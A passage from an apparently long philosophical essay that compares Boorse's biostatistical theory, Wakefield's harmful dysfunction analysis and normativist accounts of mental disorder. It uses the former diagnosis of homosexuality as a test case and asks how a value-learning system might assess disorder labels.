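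Kingma then imagined a rival theory, the XST, which is the same as Boorse's but adds sexual orientation as a reference class. On Boorse's theory, a gay man has a disease because his desires interfere with a function that is typical of men his age. On the XST, the right comparison is with other gay men, and he is healthy. Whether homosexuality is a disease therefore depends on which theory is the right account of health, and Kingma argued that no empirical fact settles that. She concluded that Boorse's theory is value-free only after someone has fixed the reference classes, and that this choice may reflect ideas about normal sexual attraction.

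*Health as a Secondary Property* takes the objection further, asking why race, postcode, hair colour or make of car should not also define a reference class. The question about race is fair, since Boorse himself wrote in 1977 that doctors might have to take race into account.

Boorse has a reason for treating sex differently from hair colour. He gives blood groups no reference classes of their own because having one of the several types is typical of humans. Female characteristics, however, occur together and form a single working system, as male ones do. Age is similar, since an infant's body enlarges its skeleton and an adult's produces eggs or sperm. This reasoning excludes reference classes based on postcodes or cars. It also counts against the XST, because gay men don't have a different set of organs working together in a different way. Kingma could still ask why being part of a coherent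 system should matter to health when other differences between groups do not.

### The replies

Kingma expected Boorse to answer as he had answered a similar objection in 1997. Boorse wrote then that choosing to build a house of wood instead of concrete is evaluative, but that doesn't make wood an evaluative concept. In the same way, people could take an interest in some other distinction, but health and disease would still be the distinction that uses reference classes based on age and sex. Kingma accepted this but objected that it leaves the theory unable to answer a contested question, because anyone who disputes the answer will also dispute the classes.

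Other naturalists have tried to answer the objection. Werkhoven (2020), in *Health and Reference Classes*, argues that the charge of circularity rests on excessive demands about method, and that people can choose between rival theories of health without evaluative commitments. Hershenov, in *A naturalist response to Kingma’s critique of naturalist accounts of disease* (2020), defends Boorse's two goals as well as his reference classes, and denies that the defence need be circular or driven by values. *On the Limits of Kingma’s Critique of Boorse’s Bio-Statistical Theory* argues that Kingma's argument about uniformity commits a fallacy of decomposition, the mistake of assuming that whatever is true of a whole is true of its parts.

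The most promising way to choose reference classes without relying on values comes from Boorse's 1977 description of his analysis as an explanatory theory of how medicine uses the word "disease". Someone can describe that usage without endorsing it, as a linguist can work out a language's grammar without approving of it. If Boorse's classes predict what doctors count as disease, and a class of heavy drinkers would predict it badly, that is a factual reason to prefer his.

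But if psychiatrists' usage is evidence, it supported Boorse until 1973, when they stopped classifying homosexuality as a disorder, and it now favours the XST on this point. Boorse avoids this result by relying only on physiological medicine. In 1975 he put the use of health vocabulary for mental conditions "on probation". His case for calling a desire diseased therefore depends on extending to desires a rule he worked out for organs.

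### Bones

Nicholas Binney has argued that doctors don't stick to Boorse's reference classes even for organs. His example in *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture* (2022) is osteoporosis, a disease in which bones lose density and break easily. Doctors usually diagnose it when an older woman's bone density is at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for young women. Boorse's theory would compare her with women of her own age, whose bones have thinned too. A woman of eighty whose bones are only a little thinner than is usual at that age can therefore have osteoporosis according to her doctor but healthy bones according to Boorse.

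In 2014 Boorse considered using young adults as the standard for all adults, which would make normal ageing pathological. This would bring the theory much closer to medical practice on osteoporosis, but it would also mean giving up separate age classes for adults. The obvious reason to give them up would be that doctors already regard thin old bones as a disease, and Kingma objected that the classes come from prior judgments of this kind.

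Doctors do compare children with others of their own age, but Binney (2024) notes in *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* that they also take account of puberty, body size, muscle mass and "bone age" (how mature the skeleton looks). Binney argues that doctors adjust these comparisons based on what they already know about health and disease, and on practical aims such as predicting fractures.

Two thirteen-year-old girls might have the same low reading, one of them small because her family is small and the other because a bowel disease has stunted her growth. If a doctor compares each girl only with girls of her own size, both may come out as normal. A sensible doctor would hesitate over the second girl because he knows why she is small. This makes it hard to maintain that the statistics come before the judgment of health.

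A defender of Boorse could say that puberty and bone age are better measures of age than a birth certificate. That seems right, but it doesn't cover body size or muscle mass. Doust, Walker and Rogers (2017), in *Current dilemmas in defining the boundaries of disease*, found similar problems with polycystic ovary syndrome, chronic kidney disease and heart attacks. They concluded that the theory gives too little guidance on where a disease begins, and that there is no value-free way to decide this. They allow that Boorse's supporters might call such practical problems irrelevant to a theoretical account. But these problems are the main difficulty for anyone who has to apply the account.

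### When most of the class has the problem

Other common diseases besides tooth decay are also awkward for a theory based on what is typical. Thorell cites two examples from the philosopher Peter Schwartz. About 30% of dogs in some breeds have a defective hip joint, and more than 17% of men over seventy have urinary trouble caused by an enlarged prostate. A rule that always counts only the lowest-functioning 2.5% as diseased would miss most of these cases.

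Boorse's wording allows a different rule. He wrote of falling a certain distance below the average, and a large group can do that if the scores don't follow a bell curve, though only up to a certain size. Suppose that in a hundred dogs, seventy have hips that score 100 and thirty have hips that score 50. The average is 85 and the standard deviation is about 23, so a line 1.96 standard deviations below the average falls at about 40, and the bad hips count as normal. They would still count as normal if they were worse, because the average would fall and the standard deviation would grow. When a class divides in this way into sound and defective members, the rule misses any defect shared by more than about a fifth of the class.

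One of Boorse's two ways of dealing with common diseases was to require every part to work normally at every place in the body. Most people may have some tooth decay, but any given spot on a given tooth is usually sound, so each cavity is still abnormal. Tooth decay is also now less of a problem for his theory in Britain, where *The dental anomaly* reports that just over a third of adults had obvious decay in the latest national survey it cites.

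Boorse also made an exception for environmental causes, so lungs irritated by polluted air count as diseased even if everyone's lungs are irritated. He accepted that, on this account, no genetic disease could be universal and the ordinary decline of old age would not be a disease.

The environmental clause works well for lungs, because doctors have a fair idea of how lungs perform in clean air, but it is much harder to apply to minds. In 1975 Boorse suggested that some neurosis could be a nearly universal environmental injury, because most cultures may harm children by filling them with anxiety about sexual pleasure and with absurd prejudices. Devout parents might reply that the same upbringing had given their children a conscience. Deciding whether an upbringing has limited a child's mind or formed it requires a view of how minds ought to turn out, which the theory was meant to do without.

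Daniel Hausman, another naturalist, prefers to drop the statistical cutoff. Hausman (2014) thinks Boorse's theory is close to the truth and offers his changes as friendly amendments. Hausman's earlier proposal, as Thorell describes it, sets the standard at what many members of the class can readily attain. Many people today can readily have sound teeth, so decay is a defect even where most people have it. This is the right answer for teeth, but what people can readily attain depends on diet, money and dentists. Thorell objects that Hausman's definition can rank parts from better to worse but can't measure how much worse one is than another.

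### What the theory implies about homosexuality

Boorse thought it could hardly be denied that one normal function of sexual desire is to promote reproduction. The desire of a man attracted only to men contributes less to reproduction than is typical for men of his age. He therefore has a pathological condition under the fourth clause. In 1975 Boorse cautiously called homosexuality a conceivable example of a disease that is not an illness, but Kingma reports that he does defend the view that it is a disease.

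This argument does not depend on the man's happiness, his neighbours' opinions or the number of his children. The clauses concern what a part is ready to do, so a gay man who had fathered four children would still have the condition, while a celibate priest with typical desires would not.

The argument depends on treating a shortfall in reproduction as enough for pathology. Thorell gives the example of a 23-year-old woman whose hormones make her ovulate very rarely but have no other noticeable effect. Compared with other women her age, her prospects are worse for reproduction but not for survival, and Boorse offers no rule for weighing the two. *Learning from disability studies to introduce the role of the individual* quotes a 2014 wording in which a contribution to either survival or reproduction suffices, so no weighing is needed. Thorell would rather have two concepts of pathology, one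 for each goal. A doctor who used them would have to say that homosexuality is at most a reproductive pathology, which sounds much less alarming and is more accurate than calling it a pathology outright.

Boorse's main answer to critics is that "pathological" implies neither that a condition is bad nor that anyone should treat it. In the 1975 paper he explained why bodily functions are nearly always worth having. A beating heart is useful whatever its owner wants to do, but desires are part of what the person wants. If a man's desires are not typical of the species, it isn't obvious why he should want them to be. The only good reason Boorse could see for a gay man to want heterosexual desires was that he would be happier with them, which he said needed evidence. If people could be just as happy with unusual desires, he found it hard to see what practical significance the diagnosis would have.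 He also warned against assuming that healthy people are socially acceptable, since an aggressive drive might well be part of the normal human mind.

This reply is consistent, and it shows that Boorse isn't condemning anyone. But most people who hear a man's desires called "pathological" will take it as a criticism, and very few of them will know Boorse's definition.

### What a filter would gain

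In Boorse's theory, a condition is pathological when some part of a person does less for survival or reproduction than the same part does in most people of that age and sex. Dislike alone can't make that true, so a value learner could use the theory to reject disorder labels when nobody can identify a part that is functioning below that level. If a man's friends say he was out of his mind to sell the house, the system would need evidence that, for instance, his memory or grasp of risk is far below what is typical at his age before it took the label literally. Without that evidence, it should drop the claim that he is disordered, although the sale may still have been a mistake.

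Using the theory the other way round, to treat every pathological desire as an error, would be dangerous, because the system would then misread a gay man as the psychiatrists of 1960 did. Boorse's own argument rules this out, because a desire can be atypical without giving the person any reason to be rid of it. A shortfall in memory or perception is better evidence of error, since people choose badly when they misremember or misperceive their options. The system would therefore need to know which function had failed, not just that the condition was pathological.

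The theory also needs data that hardly anyone has. In 1975 Boorse assumed, for the sake of discussion, that the mind has natural functions and that recognised mental disorders interfere with them. Researchers can measure memory against age norms, but they have no comparable scores for how well grief or trust functions. A test that required such scores would reject valid diagnoses along with invalid ones, much as Szasz's test does.

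Someone would also have to enter the reference classes by hand. A designer who added sexual orientation as a class would reverse the result for the gay man, and one who added heavy drinking would classify drinkers' damaged livers as healthy. But a short written list of goals, classes and cut-offs is much easier to challenge than a dislike spread across thousands of labels. A critic who found no entry for sexual orientation in the list would know exactly which decision to dispute.

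## Asking what a mechanism evolved to do: Wakefield's harmful dysfunction analysis

Boorse's theory requires statistics that nobody has for grief or trust. In 1992, Jerome Wakefield, a professor of social work at New York University, proposed instead to judge whether part of a person's mind has failed by asking what it evolved to do and whether it can still do it.

### The two conditions

According to the harmful dysfunction analysis, a person's state is a disorder if and only if two things are true of it.

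1. It harms the person, or deprives them of a benefit, by the standards of their own culture.
2. It results from the inability of some internal mechanism to perform its natural function. A natural function is an effect of the mechanism that belongs to the evolutionary explanation of why the mechanism exists and has the structure it has.

Suppose two men have not left their flats for a month because the street terrifies them. One has a gang outside that has threatened to kill him. The other lives in a quiet town and knows nobody means him harm. Both are losing their jobs and friends, so both meet the harm condition. Only the man in the quiet town seems to meet the dysfunction condition, because fear evolved to keep people away from danger and the threatened man's fear is doing that.

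A checklist of symptoms would not distinguish the two men. Wakefield has criticized the DSM on these grounds for three decades. In 2007, he and the sociologist Allan Horwitz argued that its criteria for depression include many people whose sadness is a normal response to a divorce or a lost job.

Wakefield (2014), in *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, expects the dysfunction condition to distinguish disorder from normal suffering, answer writers like Szasz who deny that mental disorders exist, and explain why psychiatry is a branch of medicine. Boorse thinks the harm condition is unnecessary, but he values the dysfunction condition as much as Wakefield does. He wrote in 1997 that any theory that requires a biological dysfunction gets nearly all the benefits of his own, including protection against the political abuse of medical language.

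### From kettles to fear

A kettle boils water, hisses and takes up space, but only boiling water is its function, because that effect explains why people make kettles. A kettle is broken if something inside it prevents it from boiling water in the conditions its makers had in mind. A kettle that fails only because the house has no electricity is not broken.

Nobody made the heart, but natural selection explains why it exists in a similar way. Ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, so hearts exist today partly because earlier hearts pumped. Biologists often say selection "designed" the heart as shorthand, but selection has no purposes.

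*Mental disorder* (Dembić, 2023) uses a more careful definition of function by the philosopher Karen Neander. On this definition, the function of a woman's heart is whatever hearts did that helped her ancestors and their relatives reproduce, and so spread the genes for hearts. A trait can have such a function only if it once varied between individuals and parents passed the variations on through their genes. Dembić concludes that anyone who ascribes such a function needs to know a lot about evolution and genetics, and should not simply trust intuition about what a trait is for.

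Wakefield applies the same account to the mechanisms behind perception, language, thirst and fear. Sight exists because it let our ancestors perceive their surroundings, and fear exists because it kept them away from predators and cliffs. A fear mechanism can fail by producing no fear at the edge of a cliff or constant fear in a safe room. For Wakefield, a mental mechanism can fail without any failure of brain tissue, just as a computer program can have a bug when every chip works.

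### Children and lifespan

A mechanism can work as it evolved to without giving its owner more children or a longer life. Robert Kendell had proposed in 1975 that a disease is a condition that reduces fertility or shortens life. Wakefield rejects any such measure, using contraception as his example. When couples use it, sexual desire may add very little to the number of children they have, but nothing has gone wrong with their desire, which works as it did in their ancestors but in a different environment. Kendell's measure can also miss a failed mechanism, since a man who has panic attacks in supermarkets may live to ninety and raise five children.

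Contraception is awkward for Boorse's theory too. If nearly everyone used it, sexual desire might no longer typically contribute to reproduction, and so would lose that function. He could avoid this by judging what is typical over a longer period, but the further back he goes, the closer his theory comes to Wakefield's.

Wakefield's analysis has a similar problem with deciding which period of a mechanism's history determines its function. The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld and the biologist Lori Marino raised it in an early and influential critique, *Mental Disorder as a Roschian Concept* (1995). Feathers may have evolved to keep birds warm and only later become useful for flight. If a function is whatever a mechanism originally evolved to do, a bird that can't fly because of defective feathers has no dysfunction as long as they keep it warm. But if only present usefulness counts, the appendix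 may have no function, and Lilienfeld and Marino conclude that appendicitis would not be a disorder.

The feathers are the easier case. In 1994 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that a trait's function depends on the recent selection that explains why the trait has survived until now. On this view, flight is a function of feathers. Appendicitis can count as a disorder whatever the appendix as a whole is for, because the cells of an inflamed appendix are dying.

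### Judging a mechanism nobody has found

When the mechanism is unknown, psychiatrists have to apply the test indirectly. They start with something that human minds or bodies reliably do and that would be hard to explain as an accident, and infer that people have some mechanism that exists because it does this. If it isn't happening in a particular person and nothing in that person's surroundings explains why, psychiatrists infer that the mechanism has failed.

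This kind of inference can be correct long before anyone finds the mechanism. In 1788 the pathologist Matthew Baillie described a body in which his students had found all the chest and abdominal organs on the wrong side, as if in a mirror. Baillie called it a departure from "the ordinary plans of nature". Wakefield thinks Baillie inferred that something had gone wrong in the man's development, although he could not have known what. Biologists have since traced the cause to cilia, tiny moving hairs that help to set the body's left and right in the early embryo, which don't turn properly in these people.

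Even this inference is disputed. Wakefield admits that nobody knows why selection favoured hearts on the left, but argues that it evidently did, so some part of the body must have the function of putting them there. Boorse replies that reversed organs work just as well and are a normal variant, like a blood group. The two leading defenders of a factual test for dysfunction therefore disagree about one of the best-understood cases, even though scientists have found the mechanism.

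In psychiatry, the evidence of a dysfunction is usually the person's reaction and the circumstances. Wakefield counts post-traumatic stress disorder as a dysfunction because coping mechanisms often haven't restored the person's balance months or even years after the danger, and because the reaction is far out of proportion to any danger that remains. He is assuming that he knows how long recovery should take and how much fear is proportionate.

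A well-designed alarm can go off when there is no danger. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse has compared anxiety to a smoke detector, which people make sensitive enough to react to burnt toast because a false alarm does less harm than a missed fire. Suppose running from a noise in the grass uses 100 calories, and failing to run from a lion does damage equivalent to losing 100,000. Running is then better on average whenever the chance of a lion is greater than 100 ÷ 100,000, or one in a thousand. Near that threshold, about 999 of every thousand flights are unnecessary even though the mechanism is working as well as it can. Someone who saw only those flights would wrongly conclude that it was broken.

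A doctor's values can also shape his guess about what a mechanism evolved to do. Suppose he believes that women evolved to want children. When a patient says she has never wanted any, he infers that her maternal mechanism has failed. He has used no moral language and may sincerely think he is doing biology. But people have long had views about what women are for, and it is hard to tell whether his guess comes from those views or from evidence about selection. The guess is right only if selection produced a distinct desire for children, and not just a desire for sex and an attachment to babies once they arrive. Whether it did is a factual question, but the doctor and his critics may both be unable to answer it.

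### By-products and normal variation

Lilienfeld and Marino's first objection is that many human abilities are not products of natural selection. People can do arithmetic and enjoy music, but probably not because these abilities helped their ancestors have more children. They are more likely to be side effects, which biologists call spandrels, of more general abilities such as reasoning and timing. Yet neurologists recognise amusia, the loss of musical ability, and acalculia, the loss of the ability to calculate, as disorders. If music and arithmetic have no natural function, it is unclear what has failed in these disorders.

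Widening the definition to include by-products would classify too many people as disordered. Lilienfeld and Marino point out that religious belief may also be a by-product. If so, an atheist whose neighbours persecute him would count as disordered, because he lacks something that minds have come to do and suffers for it. An athlete who lost her livelihood through ordinary wear and tear could also count as disordered.

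Wakefield answers that the ability a person has lost need not be the mechanism that failed. A stroke that destroys a woman's sense of melody damages brain tissue that evolved to do something, even if it did not evolve for music. *Wakefield & Exaptation*, a paper on this exchange, objects that this answer creates further difficulties.

A man who has never been able to tell one tune from another, but who hears, speaks and recognises tones of voice as well as anyone, poses a difficulty for Wakefield's analysis. If all the man's evolved mechanisms are doing their evolved jobs, Wakefield should say that he has no disorder. Perhaps that is right, and the man is simply unmusical. But if Wakefield insists that some mechanism must have failed, and the only evidence is the man's trouble with tunes, he is assuming what he needs to show. Reading disorder raises the same problem, since writing is far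 too recent for a reading mechanism to have evolved. To call it a disorder, Wakefield needs independent evidence that something else has failed, such as the processing of speech sounds.

The objection about variation is stronger. Natural selection usually leaves a wide range of temperaments, and the best response for one person may depend on their other traits. Lilienfeld and Marino mention evidence that people with poor coping resources are more prone to post-traumatic stress, perhaps because they need longer to process what happened. Wakefield had criticised the DSM for using a six-month rule in one diagnosis, arguing that the passage of time alone can't turn a normal condition into a disorder. Lilienfeld and Marino answered that his own standard of "months and even years" for post-traumatic stress was just as arbitrary.

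They thought that even in principle, better evidence about evolution could not reveal the exact point at which a slow recovery becomes a failed one, because natural selection did not produce one. Physical medicine has the same problem with high blood pressure, which has no sharp boundary with the normal range.

Wakefield can accept that the boundary between disorder and non-disorder is vague and still say that the two differ. No exact size separates a pond from a lake, but Lake Superior is not a pond. This answer works well for clear cases, such as someone who has heard hostile voices for ten years. It doesn't help with a widow still grieving thirteen months after her spouse's death, and people usually need a criterion for borderline cases like hers.

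Lilienfeld and Marino concluded, more radically, that science cannot settle whether a given condition is a disorder and that scientists should stop asking. They think scientists can still study the condition and society can still decide whom to treat. Following the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, they argued that people judge whether something is a disorder by how closely it resembles a typical example, with schizophrenia close to it and premenstrual syndrome near the edge. They also argued that no feature is common to all disorders and found only in them. In *Essentialism Revisited*, Lilienfeld and Marino (1999) suggest that the typical example is a person with something wrong in body or mind that needs fixing.

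They may be right about how people use the word "disorder". But resemblance to a typical patient can't show that a consensus is wrong, because the consensus determines who counts as typical.

### Defences and mismatches

In some of the most familiar illnesses, the body's mechanisms seem to be working as they evolved to. Fever and coughing help the body fight flu, and vomiting after eating bad food gets rid of the poison. Lilienfeld and Marino argue that a patient who fails to vomit after eating bad food is the one with the dysfunction.

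Wakefield and Boorse both answer, convincingly, that the dysfunction is the flu virus taking over cells, using them to copy itself and damaging or killing them. The cough is a defence against this.

Depression is a harder case because there is no virus to identify. Some evolutionary theorists suggest that low mood after a loss conserves energy and attracts help. The philosophers Dominic Murphy and Robert Woolfolk argued in 2000 that depression could therefore be both an adaptation and a disorder. Wakefield replied that selection may have favoured moderate low mood, but what doctors call a depressive disorder lies well outside that range and isn't a useful strategy "by any stretch of the imagination".

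Dembić doubts that extremes always lie outside the range that selection favoured. She imagines a population in which everyone has either very high fear or none. The fearful people do badly, but if the fearless ones do worse, selection favours very high fear, and extreme fear would be what the mechanism evolved to produce. No one knows whether anything like this happened in human history, but the example shows that a severe and unhelpful trait doesn't prove that a mechanism has failed.

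A mechanism may also be working as it evolved to, but in surroundings that have changed. Some people with a blood phobia faint at the sight of blood because their heart rate and blood pressure drop. Lilienfeld and Marino suggest that the phobia comes from a response that once helped wounded people lose less blood, which matters much less now that there are bandages.

Garson, in *The Developmental Plasticity Challenge to Wakefield's View*, raises a related problem. Some mechanisms may have evolved to adjust people to their childhood surroundings. For example, a boy in a violent home might become watchful and quick to anger because boys who responded this way once fared better in a violent world. If he later works in a peaceful office, he will lose jobs and friends because of his temper, even though none of his mechanisms need have failed.

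Wakefield usually holds that mismatches are not disorders, however much trouble they cause. This view is consistent, and it can be humane because it locates the fault in the fit between a person and their environment. But it implies that some people with severe phobias might not have disorders, depending on what happened to their ancestors.

### History and culture

Garson's paper is a chapter in *Defining Mental Disorder* (MIT Press, 2021), edited by Faucher and Forest. The book is the first book-length collection of philosophers' responses to Wakefield, and it includes his detailed replies. Faucher and Forest say that philosophers are notably sceptical of his analysis. Greenberg (2025), reviewing the book, objects that the debate left out people who live with its consequences, namely survivors of psychiatric institutions and the scholars and activists of the mad pride movement.

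Several of the chapters concern whether dysfunction has to be defined by evolutionary history, since most mental mechanisms have left no fossils. One alternative, which Wakefield discusses at length in his replies to Murphy, is to define a part's function by its present causal role in a larger system. Researchers can study causal roles in a laboratory without guessing about the distant past. But a part can contribute to many things. The blood vessels that feed a tumour have a causal role in its growth, yet nobody thinks a tumour with a poor blood supply is malfunctioning. Someone therefore has to choose which of a system's activities matter, and that choice could bring values back in, whereas the evolutionary definition doesn't require anyone to choose.

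Wakefield compares disorder to water to explain how people could know about functions without knowing their history. Long before chemistry, people understood that water was the thirst-quenching stuff in rivers and lakes, and chemists later discovered what it was made of. Similarly, people could see that eyes were for seeing before Darwin explained how eyes came to exist. Wakefield therefore argues first that "harmful dysfunction" describes what people mean by "disorder", and then that evolution is the best scientific theory of what functions and dysfunctions are.

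Separating the two steps helps Wakefield answer an objection about evolutionary by-products, or spandrels. Murphy and Woolfolk had argued that a mental disorder of a spandrel was possible, and Wakefield replied that nobody had produced one. Dembić objects that if Wakefield is analysing a concept, a possible case is enough to refute him. But the evolutionary step is a theory about the world, so he can reasonably ask for an actual case before giving it up. He can't, however, treat that step as true by definition whenever a counterexample appears. *Medical Disorder Is Not a Black Box Essentialist Concept*, Fagerberg's 2023 review of the MIT volume, makes a more general objection, rejecting the comparison with water, according to which disorders share a hidden essence that scientists can discover.

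A more basic objection is that nobody can separate the evolved part of the mind from the cultural part. The anthropologist Tim Ingold argues that genes contain no plan of an organism independent of the conditions in which it develops. If he is right, people learn to grieve in particular places, and there is no inborn mechanism for grief that culture later modifies.

A mechanism can develop differently in different environments and still fail in a recognisable way. Bones develop differently in people who walk a lot, and doctors can still recognise a fracture. Failure is harder to identify in emotions. In Japan, widows commonly talk to their dead husbands at an altar in the house, sometimes for decades. A psychiatrist who wants to know whether a widow's grief mechanism has failed needs to know what a working one looks like, and that seems to depend on where she lives. Wakefield meant culture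 to enter the analysis only through harm, but in a case like this it also affects the judgment of dysfunction.

### A rival that drops biology

Dembić thinks these disputes are a good reason to define mental disorder without mentioning evolution. She also objects that the failure of a biological function does not explain what makes a mental disorder specifically mental. On her view, people have a mental disorder if and only if they are unable to respond adequately to some of the reasons available to them, in some of their thinking, feeling or acting. A person's ability to respond counts as too low when its limits harm them.

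The man who won't eat because he believes his food is poisoned may know that his wife eats from the same dish every evening and stays well, but be unable to take this into account as a reason to think the food is safe. On her view, he clearly has a mental disorder if he goes hungry as a result, whether the cause is a damaged brain, a terrible childhood or a mechanism that evolved to detect poisoners.

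Dembić proposes a useful concept for science and for decisions about treatment and responsibility, and she is willing to depart from some existing uses of the word "disorder". Her approach fits delusions and phobias well. It also plausibly implies that homosexuality is not a disorder, because a man who loves another man for being kind and attractive is responding to reasons as well as anyone who marries a woman on the same grounds.

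It is less clear that the approach could have convinced someone who disagreed. A psychiatrist in 1960 might have said that the man had excellent reasons to want a wife and was unable to respond to them. Dembić wants to judge people by norms of reasons, not by social, legal or moral norms, but people tend to confuse the two. Her account also has to separate being unable to respond to a reason from being unwilling to, which was the difficulty with Caplan's gun-to-the-head test. Still, whether someone can respond to reasons is closer to what a value learner needs to know than what fear evolved to do.

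### Homosexuality

Wakefield's analysis doesn't settle whether homosexuality involves a dysfunction. Attraction to the opposite sex so obviously helped our ancestors reproduce that its absence can look like a failure. But biologists have suggested that genes which make some men gay may make their relatives more fertile, in which case selection could have kept those genes. Same-sex attraction might also be a by-product, or part of the wide variation that selection leaves. These are hypotheses, and Wakefield calls the factual question "hopelessly controversial".

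Wakefield can leave open whether homosexuality involves a dysfunction because a disorder requires both dysfunction and harm, so a condition that does no harm is not a disorder either way. He thinks this is how Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who led the case for removing the diagnosis, got past the deadlock in 1973. According to Wakefield, Spitzer never reached a settled opinion on the dysfunction. He argued instead that in a crowded world where most heterosexuals used birth control, society no longer saw reproduction as the main point of love and sex. People increasingly valued mutual affection and satisfaction, which two men can have. A gay man therefore need not suffer any harm apart from the effects of oppression.

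Wakefield distinguishes Spitzer's argument from a political one that some psychiatrists probably accepted, that homosexuality was a disorder but the manual should drop it because the label did damage. Spitzer claimed that without harm there was no disorder to list. The same reasoning let him keep other unusual sexual desires in the manual, as failures of the ability to have a loving relationship with another person.

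Boorse noticed that Spitzer counted the pain of social disapproval and illegality as harm for some other desires but ignored it for homosexuality, and Wakefield accepts the criticism. Boorse also disputes Wakefield's appeal to evolving social values, as Boorse's own theory requires.

Wakefield reaches the more attractive verdict, but his reasoning is a problem for anyone who expected the dysfunction condition to stop a society from turning its dislikes into diagnoses. In the most famous example of that happening, the condition does not settle whether there is a disorder, so the verdict depends on the culture's values.

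The factual condition is still useful in other cases, much as Boorse's is. A government that calls its critics insane would have to suggest what in them has stopped working, and it probably can't. Without that, there is no basis for inferring a failed mechanism, and a value learner could reject the label without asking anyone about harm.

For desires, the learner would often have to record the dysfunction as unknown, and its designer would have to decide whether to keep the label in those cases. Keeping it until someone proves that no mechanism has failed would have preserved the diagnosis of homosexuality in 1960. Requiring evidence of a failure first would have removed that diagnosis, but it might also remove prolonged grief and much of the rest of the diagnostic manual.

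The harm condition could settle the question, but in 1960 most Americans regarded a life without a wife and children as a serious loss for a man. By the standards of his culture, such a man was harmed, and he would have remained so until those standards changed. A learner that asked about harm would be relying on much the same people who had supplied the label.

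## Asking who is harmed, and by what

Wakefield treats harm as one of two conditions for disorder. Normativists rely mainly on value judgments and use no factual standard for how a mind or body ought to work.

### Disvalue with an inner cause

Peter Sedgwick, a British socialist writer trained in psychology, defended this view in the early 1970s as an answer to Szasz. He argued that bodily illness depends on values too. When a parasite grows on potatoes, people call it blight because they want to eat the potatoes. Someone who wanted to grow the parasite would see a successful crop.

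Many unwelcome states, such as poverty, are not illnesses. Sedgwick added that people speak of illness when they explain the unwelcome state by something inside the person. A man who can't raise his arm because someone has tied it down is not ill, but a man who can't raise it because of a torn muscle has an injury. For a normativist of this kind, a disorder is an unwelcome state with an inner cause.

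The simplest version of the view counts far too many conditions as disorders, because the inner cause need not be a failure of any function. Red hair has an inner cause, since it is inherited, so if a village despised red hair, every redhead there would have a disorder by this definition.

Later normativists avoid this by being stricter about whose values count. Derek Bolton, a British philosopher and clinical psychologist, doubts that anyone can separate what evolution contributed to the mind from what upbringing did. He therefore bases the concept of disorder on the distress and disability that bring people to clinics, rather than on conduct that bothers their neighbours. Cooper likewise requires the condition to be bad for the person who has it. So the villagers' contempt isn't enough to make red hair a disorder, though a red-haired child whom the others bully is certainly suffering.

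Normativists also offer an explanation for why bodily medicine looks so much more factual than psychiatry. *Normative preconditions for the assessment of mental disorder* takes this explanation from the psychiatrist and philosopher Bill Fulford. People mostly agree on what makes a strawberry good, so calling one good sounds like a plain description, but they disagree about what makes a picture good. Fulford thinks people similarly agree about what is good or bad for the heart, but disagree about emotion, desire and sexuality. On his account, a broken leg is bad by everyone's values, so nobody notices that a value is involved.

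The standard objection to normativism is that it can't explain how a diagnosis that fit the values of its time could have been mistaken. In 1960 most psychiatrists and most of the public thought it bad for a man to desire other men, and they attributed the desire to something inside him. If that is all "disorder" means, psychiatrists were correct to diagnose homosexuality as a disorder in 1960, and the diagnosis became wrong only when opinion changed.

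Normativists can reply that values themselves can be wrong. Slave owners were wrong about slavery even when everyone they respected agreed with them. Psychiatrists in 1960 were likewise wrong to believe that loving men was bad for their male patients, so their diagnosis was mistaken even then. This is a good answer for anyone who thinks that some moral views are better than others. But a critic in 1960 would have had to win the moral argument without help from the criterion before he could apply it.

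A value judgment is easier to challenge when it depends on a fact. For example, a psychiatrist who thought homosexuality was bad for men because it made them miserable was making a claim that contented gay men could refute.

### Whether a disorder has to be harmful

Wakefield argues, against Boorse, that doctors themselves require a disorder to be harmful. Every sperm sample contains some defective cells that can't swim properly, but a pathologist who finds too few of them to affect fertility reports that the man is healthy. Kidney donors lack an organ, but Wakefield cites studies in which they lived as long as comparable people and were no less successful in having children. He thinks doctors are literally right to tell donors that the operation won't damage their health. In his view, Boorse mistakes having a diseased part for being a diseased person.

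Boorse answers that medical books don't draw this line. Anyone with an inflamed prostate has prostatitis, even if it never troubles him. About one person in ten has a fungal infection of the foot at any given time, many without knowing it. Dermatologists call it a disease whether or not it itches. They also list warts and cherry angiomas (tiny red dots made of widened blood vessels), and describe both as harmless.

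Wakefield has an angioma on his abdomen and says that nobody would seriously consider it a medical disorder. He explains its listing in the ICD by noting that the classification includes codes for billing, such as one for a normal birth. Boorse replies that the ICD lists angiomas under a title containing the word "diseases", unlike its codes for pregnancy and birth.

Boorse's position fits medical books better than Wakefield's. He concludes, uncomfortably for psychiatry, that if the DSM uses Wakefield's concept and the rest of medicine doesn't, psychiatry has a different idea of disorder from other specialties. But the dispute matters less to someone judging labels that call a person's desires or choices mistaken, because a doctor who identifies a harmless wart isn't telling the patient that anything he wants or chooses is an error.

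The philosophers Amoretti and Lalumera (2019), in *Harm should not be a necessary criterion for mental disorder*, argue that a harm requirement misses genuine cases. People who hoard until they can't use their rooms often report less distress than their circumstances would suggest, because they have little insight into their situation. Someone with a severe alcohol addiction may keep his job and his marriage for years. If such people feel no distress and still function, the requirement would deny them a diagnosis, and perhaps treatment.

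Cooper, by contrast, holds that schizophrenia is a disease in someone for whom it is bad, but not in someone for whom it is good. Some members of the mad pride and neurodiversity movements similarly describe themselves as different rather than disordered. Amoretti and Lalumera reply with the example of Hans Castorp, the hero of Thomas Mann's *The Magic Mountain*, who on one reading is glad to have tuberculosis. Nobody would conclude that his lungs were healthy. Amoretti and Lalumera would rather say that the same disease can harm one person and not another. For example, a man who has taken a vow of chastity can have an erectile disorder that does him no harm.

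The comparison with tuberculosis is weaker than it looks. Doctors can see the damage the bacteria do to Castorp's lungs regardless of how he feels about it, but nobody can point to similar damage in a woman who hears voices and values them. Without the harm requirement, the case for calling her disordered rests entirely on a claim that some mechanism has failed.

Amoretti and Lalumera seem to recognise the difficulty, because they would keep harm for now in the criteria for particular diagnoses. For gambling disorder and restless legs, where the dysfunction is doubtful, they would let distress or disability make up for the uncertainty. This is a sensible rule for deciding whom to help, but it provides poor evidence of disorder, since a gambler can be miserable because he has lost his house, whether or not he has a mental dysfunction.

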